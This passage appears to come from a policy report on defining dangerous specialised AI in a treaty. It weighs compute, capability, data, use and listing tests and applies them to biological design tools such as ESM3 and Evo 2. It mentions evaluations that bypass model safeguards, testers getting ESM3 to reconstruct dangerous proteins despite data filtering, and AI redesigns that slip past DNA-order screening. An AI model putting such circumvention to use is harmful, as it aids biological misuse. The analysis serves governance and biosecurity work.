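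## Choosing the test that identifies a system

Besides a severity standard, the treaty needs a test for identifying dangerous systems, because the standard doesn't show which ones they are. The test needs to connect the harm to something people can observe, such as the computing used to build a system, its results in trials, its training data, its makers' purpose, or its inclusion on a list.

For any test, a drafter should ask who holds the evidence needed to apply it and how early anyone can get that evidence. Timing matters most for small specialised systems, because no government can recall a program that thousands of people have already downloaded.

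### Training compute

A compute threshold covers every model that took more than a stated number of FLOP to train. For most current language models, engineers estimate that number as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or small pieces of data, that the model processes in training. In a protein model, a token is usually one amino acid. A developer who plans a model with 100 million parameters and 170 billion tokens can therefore expect to use about 10^20 FLOP, the figure assumed so far for the protein program.

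Developers know *N* and *D* before they start training, so compute is the easiest test to apply early. Scher and colleagues would have states report every training run above 10^22 FLOP before it begins, along with the code and data. For the EU, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pre-training, the long first stage of training. As a precedent for a numerical limit, Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They argue that such caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words.

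Training compute is a fair guide to general ability because large language models all learn in much the same way, by predicting the next token in large amounts of text. More compute tends to improve these predictions across subjects that require different knowledge, such as contract law, football and organic chemistry. Developers also use similar designs and overlapping data. A model trained with a hundred times as much compute as another from the same year is therefore very likely to be more capable overall.

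But the formula does not include subject matter. Two protein programs with the same *N* and *D* have the same *C*, even if one was trained on plant enzymes and the other on the proteins that viruses use to enter human cells. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, expects compute to be a less reliable sign of risk for biological tools than for language models, because biological tools vary more. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says in *Risky Business* that biological design tools need less compute to become highly capable because their data and tasks are narrower.

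Nobody could enforce a threshold lowered to 10^20 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. At that rate, one chip would train the protein program in just over a day, and the MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 such chips outside monitored facilities. The lower threshold would also cover many harmless models. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that even a high compute threshold can cover climate models while missing misinformation bots that use little compute.

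Compute thresholds also become outdated. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take about 3.7 × 10^22 in three years. A limit of 10^24 FLOP that just excluded the ability at signing would then be 27 times too high. After a little more than four years, the ability would take less than 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the MIRI draft requires no approval.

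The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If the compute needed falls twofold each year, the same ability would still take 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP after three years, but if it falls fivefold each year, the ability would take 8 × 10^21 FLOP, and monitors would already be unable to see it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, or falls a little under threefold a year. That estimate came from general language models, and progress on proteins could easily be faster or slower.

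### The EU's ageing threshold

The EU has spent more than a year arguing about this problem. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. (The Act already lets a developer argue that its model is an exception, so they presumably wanted something easier to use.)

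The European Commission can change the threshold without reopening the Act. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, the Commission still hadn't committed to doing so by April 2026, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months and the rules would become enforceable in August. In November 2026 the Act's scientific panel was still deciding the scope of its first work, on subjects including evaluations and cyber, chemical and biological risks. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* doesn't mention a new threshold.

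Both sides of that argument call the threshold outdated, but it could be too low or too high. Developers keep using more compute, so more models exceed it each year, and governments that worry about red tape want to raise it. Meanwhile, better algorithms make models below the threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it. The EU can justify raising it because its test for high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced models at the time. A treaty that aims to prevent a fixed level of harm can't, because a dangerous model doesn't become safer when stronger ones appear. Negotiators who copy the EU's threshold should expect companies to push for a higher one even as smaller models become dangerous.

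### Measured capability

A capability threshold covers systems that can do certain things in tests. Scher and colleagues would prefer this to counting FLOP, but they reject it because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before its developer trains it. The MIRI draft compensates a little by letting the treaty's technical body examine copies of a model partway through training and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. This power applies only to runs large enough to monitor.

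The usual method is a dangerous-capability evaluation. Testers choose an ability relevant to the harm, such as planning the production of a toxin, and write tasks that serve as proxies for it. They set a pass mark, switch off or get around the system's safeguards, and run the tasks. To assess marginal risk, they can also run a trial in which one group of people has the system and the internet while a second group has only the internet. The difference between the groups' results estimates what the system adds.

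A test's result depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose the protein program produces a working design in 1 of every 100 attempts. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.99^*k*, which is about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. A laboratory that stopped after 10 would probably report that the program lacks the ability, while a patient attacker would almost certainly get a working design. Testers can also raise the success rate itself by writing better instructions, connecting the program to other tools or training it further on relevant data. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the effects of such changes are unpredictable, because the same model can then behave very differently even on what looks like the same task.

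Passing a test proves that a system has the ability, but a system that fails may still have it, because the testers may not have made enough effort to find it. A treaty therefore has to specify in advance the number of attempts, the budget, the permitted tools and the amount of extra training the system receives. It should also specify who runs the tests. The developer controls the model and has an incentive to prefer less thorough testing, so outside testers would need access to the model itself, not just to a website for using it.

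*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission on the German parliament's lobby register, argues that relying fully on benchmarks, or standard test sets, gives companies little legal certainty. It notes that there are no agreed methods and that benchmarks saturate, meaning that models reach the top scores and the test stops separating them. It proposes keeping compute as the measure for now, with a capability test as an option. Saturation matters less for a danger threshold than for a ranking. If every new protein program passes a sound test of toxin design, the test still works, and the treaty has to cover more systems. The lack of agreed methods is an obstacle, because two states using different tests could reach different verdicts on the same system.

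A specialised system should be easier to evaluate than a chatbot on the task it was built for. Wang and colleagues explain that such a system has an obvious target, a limited range of inputs and results that other evaluators can reproduce. For example, an evaluator can give the protein program sequences whose structures laboratories have already measured and count the correct answers. But a danger test concerns a different task, and often nobody knows the right answers.

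Halstead explains why testing biological tools for dangerous capabilities could itself be hazardous. Chatbot testers mostly check whether the system can pass on dangerous knowledge that experts already have, so an expert can mark the answers. With a biological tool, they may need to know whether it can produce something new, such as the design of a deadlier virus. A convincing design would itself be dangerous information, and the only sure way to check it would be to make the virus and study it. A treaty that required such proof would therefore require laboratories to create the danger it was meant to prevent.

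As a safer first step, Halstead recommends that governments list the capabilities that worry them and then search published research for signs that released tools already have them. The search involves no experiments and creates no new designs, though Halstead would keep the results from the public because they could point people to dangerous work. The search also comes late, because most leading biological tools are open source and anyone can get the program by the time there is a paper to review.

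Reviews like these will make mistakes, and because dangerous tools are rare, most of the tools flagged could be harmless. For example, a government might review 1,000 tools, of which 10 are dangerous. If the review finds 9 of the 10 but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, it will flag about 59 tools, about 50 of them harmless. That result would justify examining the 59 tools more closely, but not banning them.

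Testers could also use harmless substitutes. For example, they could check whether a program can redesign a virus that infects only bacteria. Success would suggest a similar ability with human viruses, although a developer could dispute how far the result carries over. The parties would have to agree on the substitute beforehand, and some would want to keep the details secret, as the United States does with its classified cyber benchmark.

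### Training data and field

A treaty can cover models by the data they learned from or the field they serve, rather than by what they can do. Regulators can apply this test before training, because the developer has to collect the data first and an inspector can examine it on site. The evidence is weaker after training, because the developer may have deleted the data and nobody can reliably reconstruct it from the finished model.

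The best-known legal example is US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. It required developers to report their plans, their protection against theft and the results of their safety tests to the government for any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. For models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, such as strings of DNA letters or amino acids, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order didn't stop anyone from training or releasing a model, and both thresholds were interim until the Commerce Department replaced them.

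The combination was clever because data identified the field and compute then excluded the smallest projects in it. But the protein program used 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of even the biological threshold, and Halstead counted only three publicly known models above that threshold. One of the three was Galactica, a language model that Meta built mainly from scientific papers, so it is doubtful that biological sequences were its "primary" data.

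The word "primarily" also created a gap for large mixed models. Suppose Model A was trained with 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP on biological sequences alone, and Model B was trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, 4% of it on biological sequences. B's biological training used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 17 times as much as A's. Yet only A's developer would have had to report, because B was below the general threshold and its data wasn't primarily biological. A developer could exploit this by padding a biological data set with ordinary text.

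A better rule would multiply total compute by the share spent on the data of concern and compare the product with the threshold. B would then be covered, and padding would not help a developer avoid the rule. The protein program would still not be covered. To include it, a drafter would have to drop the compute minimum, which would also bring in every university model of wheat genes unless the treaty described the data more narrowly.

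NTI argues that governments should consider both the amount and the kind of data to judge biological tools before anyone uses them. The lobby-register submission rejects data as a measure because quality matters more than volume. These positions can be reconciled, since a simple count of sequences would be a poor measure for the reason the submission gives, but the kind of data can reveal a lot about a tool. A million ordinary protein sequences may matter less than a thousand laboratory measurements of how mutations help a virus spread between mammals. A test that described such measurements narrowly would cover few harmless tools.

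Developers would look for ways around that description. Wang and colleagues cite the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which applied to plants altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and obtained similar commercial traits by a method that may be as risky or riskier. A treaty that covered models trained on protein sequences might likewise encourage laboratories to train on three-dimensional protein structures. Users could also add the missing data by training a harmless public model a little further, so the test has to cover later training by anyone as well as the original run.

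### Intended use

A law based on intended use covers a system because of what its makers or users want it for. The evidence is in design documents, contracts, advertising and emails, nearly all of which the developer holds. A regulator can apply the test at the planning stage if the developer is candid, but plans change, and people who build weapons in secret usually leave that purpose out of their public materials.

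According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, the framers of the EU's AI Act built it around the context in which people use an AI system, then added compute thresholds for general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. As a result, the Act has separate regimes. A system is "high-risk" if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring and credit scoring, while a model's systemic risk depends on its capabilities. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that could go into many machines, civilian or military.

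The protein program falls under neither regime. Halstead points out that developers don't intend biological tools for weapons, and that weapons aren't among the listed uses. The Commission can add uses within the list's existing areas, but adding a new area requires amending the Act. The test is as much at fault as the list, because a laboratory that intends to make vaccines will always pass a test of intention, and the danger comes from whoever copies its work.

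The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since 2 January 2025, covers some AI systems because of their intended use and others because of the computation used to train them. It restricts American investment in Chinese companies that develop certain technologies, including some AI. Investors may not back a company developing an AI system of any size for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use. They also may not back a company developing a system for any purpose if training it takes more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if it learns mainly from biological sequences. In less sensitive cases they may invest but must notify the Treasury.

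| | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Outbound rule, investment banned | Outbound rule, investor must notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| General compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^23 |
| Threshold for mainly biological data | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^23 |
| End use | Not a criterion | Military, intelligence or mass surveillance | Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots |

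The most useful part of the design is that either purpose or size can bring a system under the rule. It would cover the launcher-finding system however little compute that system took, because target identification is one of the rule's examples of military use. It would also cover the protein program if an army laboratory built it to design toxins. But it would not cover a university's identical copy, which an army could then download.

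The rule also shows how people can apply a use test when someone else holds the evidence. American investors must make a reasonable inquiry into the Chinese company's business, and they are responsible for what they had reason to know. A treaty could put a similar duty on cloud companies and research funders, who see more of a developer's plans than a foreign government does.

Congress gave the programme a statutory basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The statute extends the countries of concern beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. It adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the technologies covered, and gives the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. The thresholds in the table come from the 2025 rule,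 so a drafter who borrows them should check whether the Treasury has replaced them.

Wang and colleagues usually favour laws about uses and consequences over laws about technical features. They would permit technical criteria only if a law about uses can't practically deal with the risk; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The protein program probably meets the first condition, since laws against making biological weapons already exist but do little to control a file anyone can copy. It might meet the second, depending on how much it adds to what skilled people can already do. A ban would probably fail the third because vaccine work would be lost, but secure storage and user checks could meet it.

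### Listing by name

A treaty can name the systems it covers. This has worked for large objects. Scher and colleagues note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed the warships to be scrapped in a table. Nobody had to argue about whether a battleship met a definition. The Commerce Department similarly named two Anthropic models in its June 2026 letter.

The developer of a listed system knows that the treaty covers it, and a court has almost nothing to interpret. However, some body must first use one of the other tests to decide what to list, so a list doesn't replace that judgement. That body also has to know the system exists. No one can list a model before its developer has at least planned it, and an unknown laboratory's program may circulate for months before anyone proposes listing it.

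Software is also much harder to identify than a battleship. Changing one parameter out of 100 million produces a different file that behaves the same way, so users could quickly evade a list that identified files by their digital fingerprints. The treaty would need to cover any model derived from a listed one. Even then, it would be unclear whether "derived" includes a new model trained on a listed model's answers without using its parameters.

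Publishing the list creates another problem. Halstead wants risk assessments kept confidential so that they don't draw attention to dangerous information, and a public list of the world's most dangerous protein programs would draw that attention and be useful to terrorists. If the list were secret, though, scientists who already had copies of the programs wouldn't know they were breaking the law. The parties could warn developers privately before a release, but they would have to publish the names of programs already in wide use.

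A list can also name what people may do. Under the MIRI draft, training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, though the technical body may make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. An approved list doesn't miss new dangers, because it excludes anything new, but anyone with a harmless new method has to wait for permission. That may be tolerable for a few dozen very large training runs, but applying the same rule to thousands of small research groups would amount to licensing most of computational biology.

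### Why "not general" is hard to test

The residual clause is meant to catch what bans on AGI and superintelligence miss. Limiting it to "specialised" or "non-general" systems would require another test to separate them from general ones, and people who have tried to write such a test have struggled. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model refers to "significant generality" and a wide range of distinct tasks. Experts from around the world worked from September 2024 to June 2025 on ways to decide which models qualify, according to the European Commission's research service (JRC, 2025).

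The EU guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or certain other kinds of output. But PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that a model meeting both conditions is excepted if it can only transcribe speech. A model above the compute threshold can therefore be excluded because its range of tasks is too narrow, so someone has to judge how wide that range is.

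The number of tasks a system performs depends on who counts them. The protein program might predict a protein's shape, estimate its stability, rank mutations and design new sequences. A biologist may count four distinct tasks, while a lawyer may count only one, protein design. Halstead finds it unclear whether the EU's definition could cover biological tools and thinks some risky ones are plainly too narrow for it. NTI, by contrast, reads the EU's rules for generative AI as including biological design tools. Halstead's reading fits the definition better, but the disagreement between two organisations working on the same risk suggests that the wording is ambiguous.

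Wang and colleagues look mainly at how developers build a model. They say a task-specific system usually learns from examples labelled with the right answers, such as sequences marked toxic or harmless. A general-purpose model learns by self-supervision, in which the training process hides parts of the data and the model fills them in. It can later be used for tasks nobody had in mind. They admit that the distinction isn't sharp. BERT, an older language model from Google, learned by self-supervision but doesn't write fluent text, and some self-supervised systems have a single purpose.

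Many protein models are in that position. Their developers hide amino acids in known sequences and train the model to restore them, which is a method typical of general-purpose AI applied to a narrow field. Conversely, a general-purpose model can be adapted to make one kind of prediction, and Wang and colleagues still count it as general-purpose. A chatbot retrained only to rank toxins, for example, would be general by origin and specialised in use.

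The distinction between models and systems adds to the confusion. Halstead expects general-purpose AI to operate biological tools for people who lack the training to use them, taking requests in plain language and returning laboratory instructions. Such a product would not be specialised, even though it contains a specialised protein model. If the treaty's clause covered only specialised systems, the developer could claim that the product was exempt from it, and also from the ban on AGI, because the product falls well short of human ability in most fields.

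Wang and colleagues are least helpful to a treaty drafter on catastrophic harm, which they describe as a risk of general-purpose AI but not of task-specific AI. A drafter who accepted that would have no use for a residual clause. Halstead, by contrast, argues that chatbots might help novices reproduce known dangers, while some biological tools could let experts go beyond them. Halstead acknowledges that nobody had published a risk assessment of such tools, so the size of the danger remains uncertain. The possibility is still enough to keep them within the scope of a security treaty.

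The clause should therefore apply to any system that meets its test, general or not. Miotti's phrase "any artificial intelligence systems" gets this right, though it has other faults. If a chatbot can design toxins as well as the protein program does, there is no good reason to exempt it because it can also do other things.

### Combining the tests

A treaty could use the tests in sequence. Developers would declare any model, however small, before training it on narrowly described kinds of data. A technical body would then examine the declared models, using published evidence first and safe substitute tasks where that evidence was not enough. It would list the models that crossed the agreed danger threshold. The treaty would cover systems built for a prohibited purpose from the start, whatever their size. Compute would remain useful for finding large general models that warrant the same examination.

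This still relies on developers to declare their work, and a laboratory could probably hide a one-day training run until someone disclosed it. No choice of test removes that weakness. The table shows how each test scores when used alone in a treaty meant to control systems like the protein program, assuming the data test has no compute minimum.

| Test | Who holds the evidence | Before training | Before release | Clear answer | Finds the protein program | Spares harmless tools |
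|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developer, with checks on chips and data centres | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Measured capability | Testers with access to the model | Poor | Fair, but some tests are hazardous | Fair, if the parties fix the testing effort | Good | Good |
| Training data or field | Developer | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Fair if the data description is narrow, otherwise poor |
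| Intended use | Developer, and partly its funders and customers | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor, unless someone builds it as a weapon | Good |
| Listing by name | The body that keeps the list | Poor | Fair, if the developer comes forward | Good | Fair, since altered copies may escape | Good |

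## Applying the definition to biological models

The protein-design program discussed so far is hypothetical, but more than a thousand AI tools for biology exist. They are the main example of systems that might pose a severe risk without being general.

### What biological models do

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the chain. ProteinMPNN, a small program from the University of Washington, proposes chains that should fold into a shape the user supplies. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, can do both. It takes part of a protein's sequence, shape or function and fills in the rest.

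Genome models do similar work with DNA. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, was trained on about nine trillion DNA letters and can generate sequences more than a million letters long. Its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews what these models have achieved in laboratories. ESM3 designed a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Researchers used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked. But producing an organism with dangerous properties is much harder than designing a protein or writing a genome. No published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen and then shown in a laboratory that it works.

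Safety rules for chatbots don't transfer well to these models. Zakaria (2026) points out in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that such rules rely on filtering content and training a model to refuse harmful requests. ESM3 receives amino acids instead of a request in words, so its input contains no stated purpose it could refuse.

Biological models could also meet the "global" half of Miotti's clause more easily than a toxin-design program, because a contagious pathogen can spread across borders.

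### ESM3 under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce dangers, including help with biological weapons. But under the Act, only general-purpose models can have systemic risk. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) applied the rules to ESM3 and concluded that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it.

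The analysis starts with the Act's definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63). The model must have "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers must be able to build it into many other products. ESM3 clearly meets the last condition, since other software can use its predictions to rank or screen proteins. The first two are doubtful, because the Act doesn't explain whether a model can be general within a single field.

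The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, support different answers on whether a protein model counts as general. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters that learned by self-supervision from a large amount of data should count as general. Even the smallest version of ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, would qualify. But Recital 99's examples are models that handle text, audio, images or video, which suggests that the legislators were thinking of something much broader than a protein model.

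The Commission's July 2025 guidelines make it unlikely that ESM3 counts as a general-purpose model. Under paragraph 17, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to paragraph 19, language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, so "language" most naturally means human language. The guidelines also exclude models that only play chess or simulate physical systems. They aren't binding, but a developer who read them would reasonably conclude that the Act imposes no obligations for ESM3.

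Article 51 alone does not solve this problem, because it applies only to models that the Commission first finds to be general-purpose. The Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the criteria for designation, in Annex XIII, mention biological sequences as a type of input and output. The Act therefore names an authority and lists criteria, both of which Miotti's residual clause lacks, but its generality test prevents the Commission from applying those criteria to ESM3.

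Qureshi and colleagues propose several remedies, which the EU could combine:

- The Commission could read "generality" broadly, declare ESM3 general-purpose and then designate it under Article 51. This is the quickest option.
- It could revise the guidelines by dropping the language requirement or by adding a test for models that perform many tasks within one field.
- The EU could amend Article 51 so that a model can pose systemic risk without being general-purpose, though this would take years.
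- It could use other laws, such as its export controls on dual-use goods, which do not currently list biological models, or the proposed Biotech Act.

In *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, Hopkins (2025) argues that the existing text could already cover biological models. Paragraph 17 refers to "language" without specifying human language, and ESM3 processes and generates sequences that follow rules much as sentences do. Paragraph 20 could also apply, because it covers models that fail the usual test but are still exceptionally general. Hopkins wants the Commission to clarify this for biological models as a group, because case-by-case decisions could treat similar models differently and miss any that nobody submits.

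The language argument is weak because the guidelines single out language for uses such as asking questions and explaining plans, and nobody can use amino acid sequences for those, even if they may resemble sentences. The paragraph 20 argument is better but could cover too many models. If predicting structures and designing sequences are distinct enough tasks to make ESM3 general, then forecasting rain, wind and temperature might make a weather model general too, and the guidelines exclude weather models by name.

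Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the training compute of the smallest ESM3, the one that anyone can download, but that figure almost certainly belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. Hopkins attributes about 10^24 FLOP to that version. By the formula in the previous section, the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, would use about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP to process ESM3's 771 billion tokens once. It would have to process them about 165 times to reach 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, while the largest version would need only two or three passes.

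If that estimate is right, the downloadable version of ESM3 is at about one-fifteenth of the 10^23 threshold, so it would fall outside paragraph 17 even if protein sequences counted as a language. The largest version would qualify, but EvolutionaryScale already offers it only through an online service with safety filters. The broad reading would therefore add legal duties for the version that already has some protection, but not for the unprotected downloadable one, unless the Commission also used paragraph 20.

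Critics of wider coverage worry that it would burden research. Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties and that the Act exempts models made solely for scientific research. The exemption protects universities, but a research model is no safer than a commercial one if someone copies it.

Amending Article 51 is the best of these remedies because it would let the Commission assess danger directly, without having to interpret "general" broadly enough to include a protein model.

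### What compute thresholds catch

Real models also show where the residual clause would matter. Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters. If each of the nine trillion DNA letters in its training data counts as one token, the formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

ProteinMPNN is at the other extreme, with fewer than two million parameters. By the same formula, it would have to train on roughly 100 trillion amino acids to use 10^21 FLOP, Miotti's lower threshold. Its training data came from the public archive of measured protein structures, which contains fewer than a billion. The formula underestimates the computation this kind of network uses, but not by enough to make up a more than 100,000-fold difference.

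The table assumes that Executive Order 14110 was still in force and that biological sequences made up most of each model's training data.

| Model | Training FLOP | Miotti's treaty | MIRI draft | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, largest version | About 2.2 × 10^24 (estimate) | Prohibited | New training run prohibited | Developer reports |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | Prohibited | New training run prohibited | Developer reports |
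| ESM3, downloadable version | About 6.5 × 10^21 (estimate) | Regulated | No approval needed | No report |
| ProteinMPNN | Far below 10^21 | Only the residual clause could apply | No approval needed | No report |

Miotti's treaty would ban the two largest models, Evo 2 and the largest version of ESM3, because of their compute alone, as it would DeepSeek-R1. Laboratories around the world would have to delete their copies of Evo 2. The largest version of ESM3 exceeds the compute limit by only 7%, so its legality could depend on whether inspectors count 16-bit operations.

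The downloadable ESM3 would be in Miotti's regulated tier, which is probably the right place for it. But a version with a seventh as many parameters would fall below the 10^21 FLOP threshold, even if it could do much the same work. A government could also use the residual clause to prohibit ESM3 instead of regulating it, if it decided the model was dangerous enough. ProteinMPNN would be covered only if the residual clause were applied to it.

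Under the MIRI draft, a laboratory could retrain the downloadable ESM3 from scratch without approval, since the run would use less than 10^22 FLOP. It could also keep using Evo 2. The executive order's requirement to report to the US government would have covered the two largest models, but only ESM3, released in 2024, appeared while the order was in force. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked it.

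These thresholds also miss changes that people make later. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on some of the viruses its developers had left out, and it gained a modest ability to recognise variants that escape immunity. Such training needs far less computing than the 10^23 FLOP that the MIRI draft allows for modifying an existing model. EvolutionaryScale removed some hazardous sequences from ESM3's training data, but testers could often get the model to reconstruct dangerous proteins anyway. Treaty assessors should therefore not count data filtering as a safeguard until they have tried to undo it.

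### How dangerous the tools are

The most systematic evidence comes from a risk index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to Zakaria, the team defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogen properties. It found 1,131 tools in 76 countries (Chan and colleagues give 1,107). The team then chose 57 advanced tools and gave each a single score based on the misuse it might assist, its maturity and how easily people could get it.

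RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case review. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Some of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that 61.5% of the high-risk tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source. It also cites a separate survey in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

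The index is useful to a drafter because it separates tools within one field. A ban on all 1,131 tools would remove about 87 for every one that the team marked red. The true ratio is unknown because nobody scored the other 1,074, but red tools are probably rarer among them, since the team chose the 57 it scored for being advanced. Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how accessible it was, which is a reason not to assume that developers already restrict access to the dangerous tools.

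Zakaria presents the index as a way to decide which tools deserve closer assessment, possibly including computational tests, so a red mark does not prove severe risk. The combined score also mixes ability with availability, so a tool's colour could improve because its developer restricted access, even if the model hadn't changed. Availability, like safeguards, should not affect which tools a treaty covers.

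Sceptics doubt that these tools add much to the real danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) emphasises that someone must make and test an AI-generated design to find out whether it works, and that many designs may not work. Laboratory skills are also hard to learn from a computer. In one randomised study that Chan and colleagues review, 153 participants tried laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. Access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the tasks, though it helped some get further. But in a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

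Those studies tested chatbots with beginners. They give good reason to doubt that a beginner with a protein model could carry out an attack, but the residual clause is also meant to address attacks by skilled teams, who already know how to work in a laboratory and might lack only the design. There is very little evidence on whether a protein model would enable such teams to carry one out.

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 might make four of them easier. They admit these judgements are subjective. They also discuss a 2025 paper by Peppin and colleagues, who consider current biological tools unlikely to increase the real-world risk.

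The two views are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose a group has a 30% chance of completing each of the seven steps, independently. Its chance of completing all seven is 0.3^7, or about 1 in 4,600. If a tool raised the chance to 45% for four of the steps, the overall chance would rise fivefold, to about 1 in 900. Now suppose the group has only a 1% chance of completing one of the remaining steps. The tool would still multiply the overall chance by five, but only from about 1 in 137,000 to 1 in 27,000.

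A tool can therefore raise risk by a large factor while the absolute risk stays small. Whether it crosses a treaty's threshold depends on how many groups try and how hard the steps it doesn't help with are. A marginal-risk test should measure the absolute increase, because a fivefold rise is compatible with almost any level of danger.

The benefits are better documented than the harms. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers used protein models during the Covid pandemic to predict which variants would spread and escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo has designed proteins that attach to their targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier methods. Another group of models produced candidate antimicrobials, 97% of which were active in experiments.

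A ban would be especially hard to reconcile with vaccine work, because predicting how a virus might escape immunity is one of the abilities that put tools on the red list. The same prediction that helps a vaccine maker prepare for the next variant might help an attacker create one, so a ban on the ability would affect vaccine makers however it was worded. Secure storage and user checks could still apply to new tools with this ability, but they would do little about the eight red tools that are already fully public.

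DNA synthesis is also easier to regulate than the software, because someone has to turn a digital design into physical DNA, usually by ordering it from a company. On 5 November 2026 the White House released a policy requiring everyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it only from certified suppliers, which must check both customers and orders. The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy places duties on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on developers of design tools. Another US policy, from July 2026, does not apply to purely computational research unless a country or other entity of concern is involved.

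Screening orders would reduce the risk from any design tool without banning it. Screening is incomplete, because orders can come from people with no federal funding, and AI can redesign a dangerous protein so that older screening software doesn't recognise it. Better software has since made some of these redesigned proteins detectable. The parties to a treaty should count effective screening when they estimate how much danger a tool adds, and they would have to revise the estimate if the screening failed.

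### When a general model runs the tool

The difficulty of using biological tools has been a safeguard of sorts. ProteinMPNN users, for example, need to prepare files, run commands and interpret the results. General-purpose AI can now do much of this work.

In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues from the biosecurity group SecureBio tested 15 language models on redesigning a protein from a virus that infects humans. They kept the virus and the intended change secret. They set one planning task and eight practical ones, which included finding published data, choosing a design tool, running ProteinMPNN and picking the best results. Each language model attempted each task ten times.

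Seven of the 15 models refused every task, and all seven were from Anthropic or OpenAI. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best among the other eight. Eleven human experts tried three of the same tasks under time limits and without AI assistants. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Human experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the work | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running the design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
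| Choosing the best designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

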